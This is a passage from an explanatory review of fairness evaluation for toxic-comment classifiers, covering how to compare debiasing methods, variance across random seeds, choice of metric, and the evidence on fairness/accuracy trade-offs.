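*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* recommends minimum standards instead of equality between groups. A platform could require, for example, that the classifier catch at least 80% of the attacks on each group and wrongly flag at most 5% of the harmless texts about each group. Making the results worse for one group never helps meet such a standard.

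### Comparing methods properly

Most methods have a setting, often written λ, that controls how much fairness counts in training. If one method is 90% accurate with a gap of 3 points and another is 91% accurate with a gap of 5, neither is clearly better, since a different λ might bring either to the other's result. Researchers should therefore train each method at many values of λ and compare the resulting curves. Han, Chi and colleagues did this in a benchmark of 45,079 training runs on census, credit, crime, photo and comment data. Raising λ made most methods fairer in a predictable way, but adversarial training gave scattered results, so an operator couldn't reliably choose a compromise. HSIC gave the best compromises overall. It uses kernels, as MMD does, to penalize statistical dependence between score and group.

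If the comparison needs a single number, a fixed limit on accuracy loss is a reasonable way to get one. Tomar considers only methods that lose at most one percentage point of accuracy compared with standard training and picks the fairest of them. Only 1.7% of the cases in which the equalized-odds thresholds narrowed a gap met that limit. The developer should apply the limit on validation data and report the result on test data. In *Fair Enough*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023) attribute systemic problems in the field to the lack of an agreed way to choose between accuracy and fairness.

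The budget also has to use a measure that a useless classifier can't satisfy. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) lists results for 56 older LLMs on 2,000 Civil Comments, half mentioning Black people and half white people. The shares of each half that OPT-66B flagged differed by only 0.2 percentage points. Its accuracy was 29.5%, and 29.4% of the comments were toxic, so it probably flagged nearly everything. Two models with accuracies just under 60% had gaps of 5.1 and 7.4 points, but were still less accurate than a classifier that flagged nothing, which would have scored 70.6%. Balanced accuracy or F1 would expose a classifier that flags everything or nothing.

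A single training run is an unreliable measure of fairness. In Tomar's census audits, the method chosen as best differed between two reruns in 53.8% of comparisons. In *FFB*, a standard classifier trained ten times on Jigsaw comments had an average accuracy of 68.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. Its violation of equalized odds between genders averaged 13.4 points, with a standard deviation of 6.5. If two methods vary this much and each gets five independent runs, the difference between their averages has a standard error of about 4 points, so the averages would have to differ by about 8 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Using the same data splits and seeds for both methods reduces this noise.

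Every method, including the standard classifier, also needs the same tuning effort. In the FairReprogram experiments, the researchers instead selected the standard classifier for accuracy and all the other methods for fairness. Copying baselines from other papers is also risky. Han, Chi and colleagues found that reported accuracies on one popular census dataset differed by up to 17 points between papers, and they point to differences in data preparation and splits.

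Finally, a method should work on a second dataset. In *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*, Han, Shen and colleagues (2022) varied the balance of labels and the strength of stereotypes in the data and found that these changes strongly affected which method did best. *Thesis Distillation* (2023) reports that the test dataset also makes a large difference to fairness scores in hate speech detection. For instance, Baldini and colleagues found that correcting verdicts for equalized odds reduced accuracy only somewhat on Civil Comments, but on HateXplain it lowered balanced accuracy by more than six points for some models.

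### Model size, seeds and simple tuning

Baldini and colleagues provide the best evidence on how much these choices matter for toxic text. They trained fourteen language models, from 12 million to 400 million parameters, with eleven random seeds each. Larger models were slightly fairer. The correlation between size and fairness gap was −0.36 on Civil Comments and −0.19 on HateXplain, so size accounted for about 13% and 4% of the variation in the gap. On HateXplain, one of the best combinations of accuracy and fairness for religion came from DistilBERT, one of the smallest models they tried.

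On Civil Comments, the larger dataset, all models were about 95% accurate. Changing the random seed moved a model's accuracy by about 1 point but its fairness gap by up to 5. The Fair Score Transformer, a post-processing method that adjusts a trained model's scores, cut BERT's gap for religion by 10 points, so debiasing had a larger effect than the seed. On HateXplain, the smaller dataset, changing the seed moved the gap for religion by 15 points or more for several models. The seed mattered at least as much as debiasing there, and some of the improvements from post-processing disappeared on the test set.

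A debiasing method should therefore beat the fairest of several ordinary training runs. However, the HateXplain test set has only 468 posts that mention religion, and the fairest of eleven models may have done well on those posts by chance. The developer should choose the model on one set and measure its gap again on another.

These are all small models by current standards, and nobody has repeated the study with the LLMs that platforms now use. An LLM's results may vary with the wording of the prompt, much as these models' results vary with the random seed. In Wang and colleagues' 2025 comparison, adding one sentence to the prompt changed FPR gaps by more than most training methods did.

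### How firm the trade-off is

Surana's 2026 comparison on Civil Comments is among the clearest recent evidence for a trade-off. Reweighting and group DRO made the ranking fairer but lowered overall AUC, with 95% confidence intervals for the loss of 0.008 to 0.019 for reweighting and 0.007 to 0.016 for group DRO. These losses were small but unlikely to be due to the choice of test comments, though the intervals don't cover variation between training runs. At a threshold of 0.5, reweighting narrowed the difference in error rates between comments mentioning an identity and other comments for only three of seven identities, and widened it for the other four. *FFB* found the same general pattern of accuracy falling as fairness rose in tables, photographs and comments.

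The researchers in these studies compared ways of training one model on one dataset, and the test data had the same skew as the training data. We would expect a trade-off under those conditions, but it is much weaker evidence about an operator who can also collect more data, correct labels or switch to a better model. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* shows accuracy and fairness rising together when the test set no longer has the skew. Wang and colleagues also raised accuracy on ordinary Civil Comments, while narrowing the FPR gaps between religions, by adding a sentence to their prompts.

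With demographic parity, the trade-off between fairness and accuracy is unavoidable once a classifier's error is as low as parity allows. With equal error rates, the trade-off depends on how good the classifier is, and current classifiers are far enough from perfect that a better one can often improve both fairness and accuracy.
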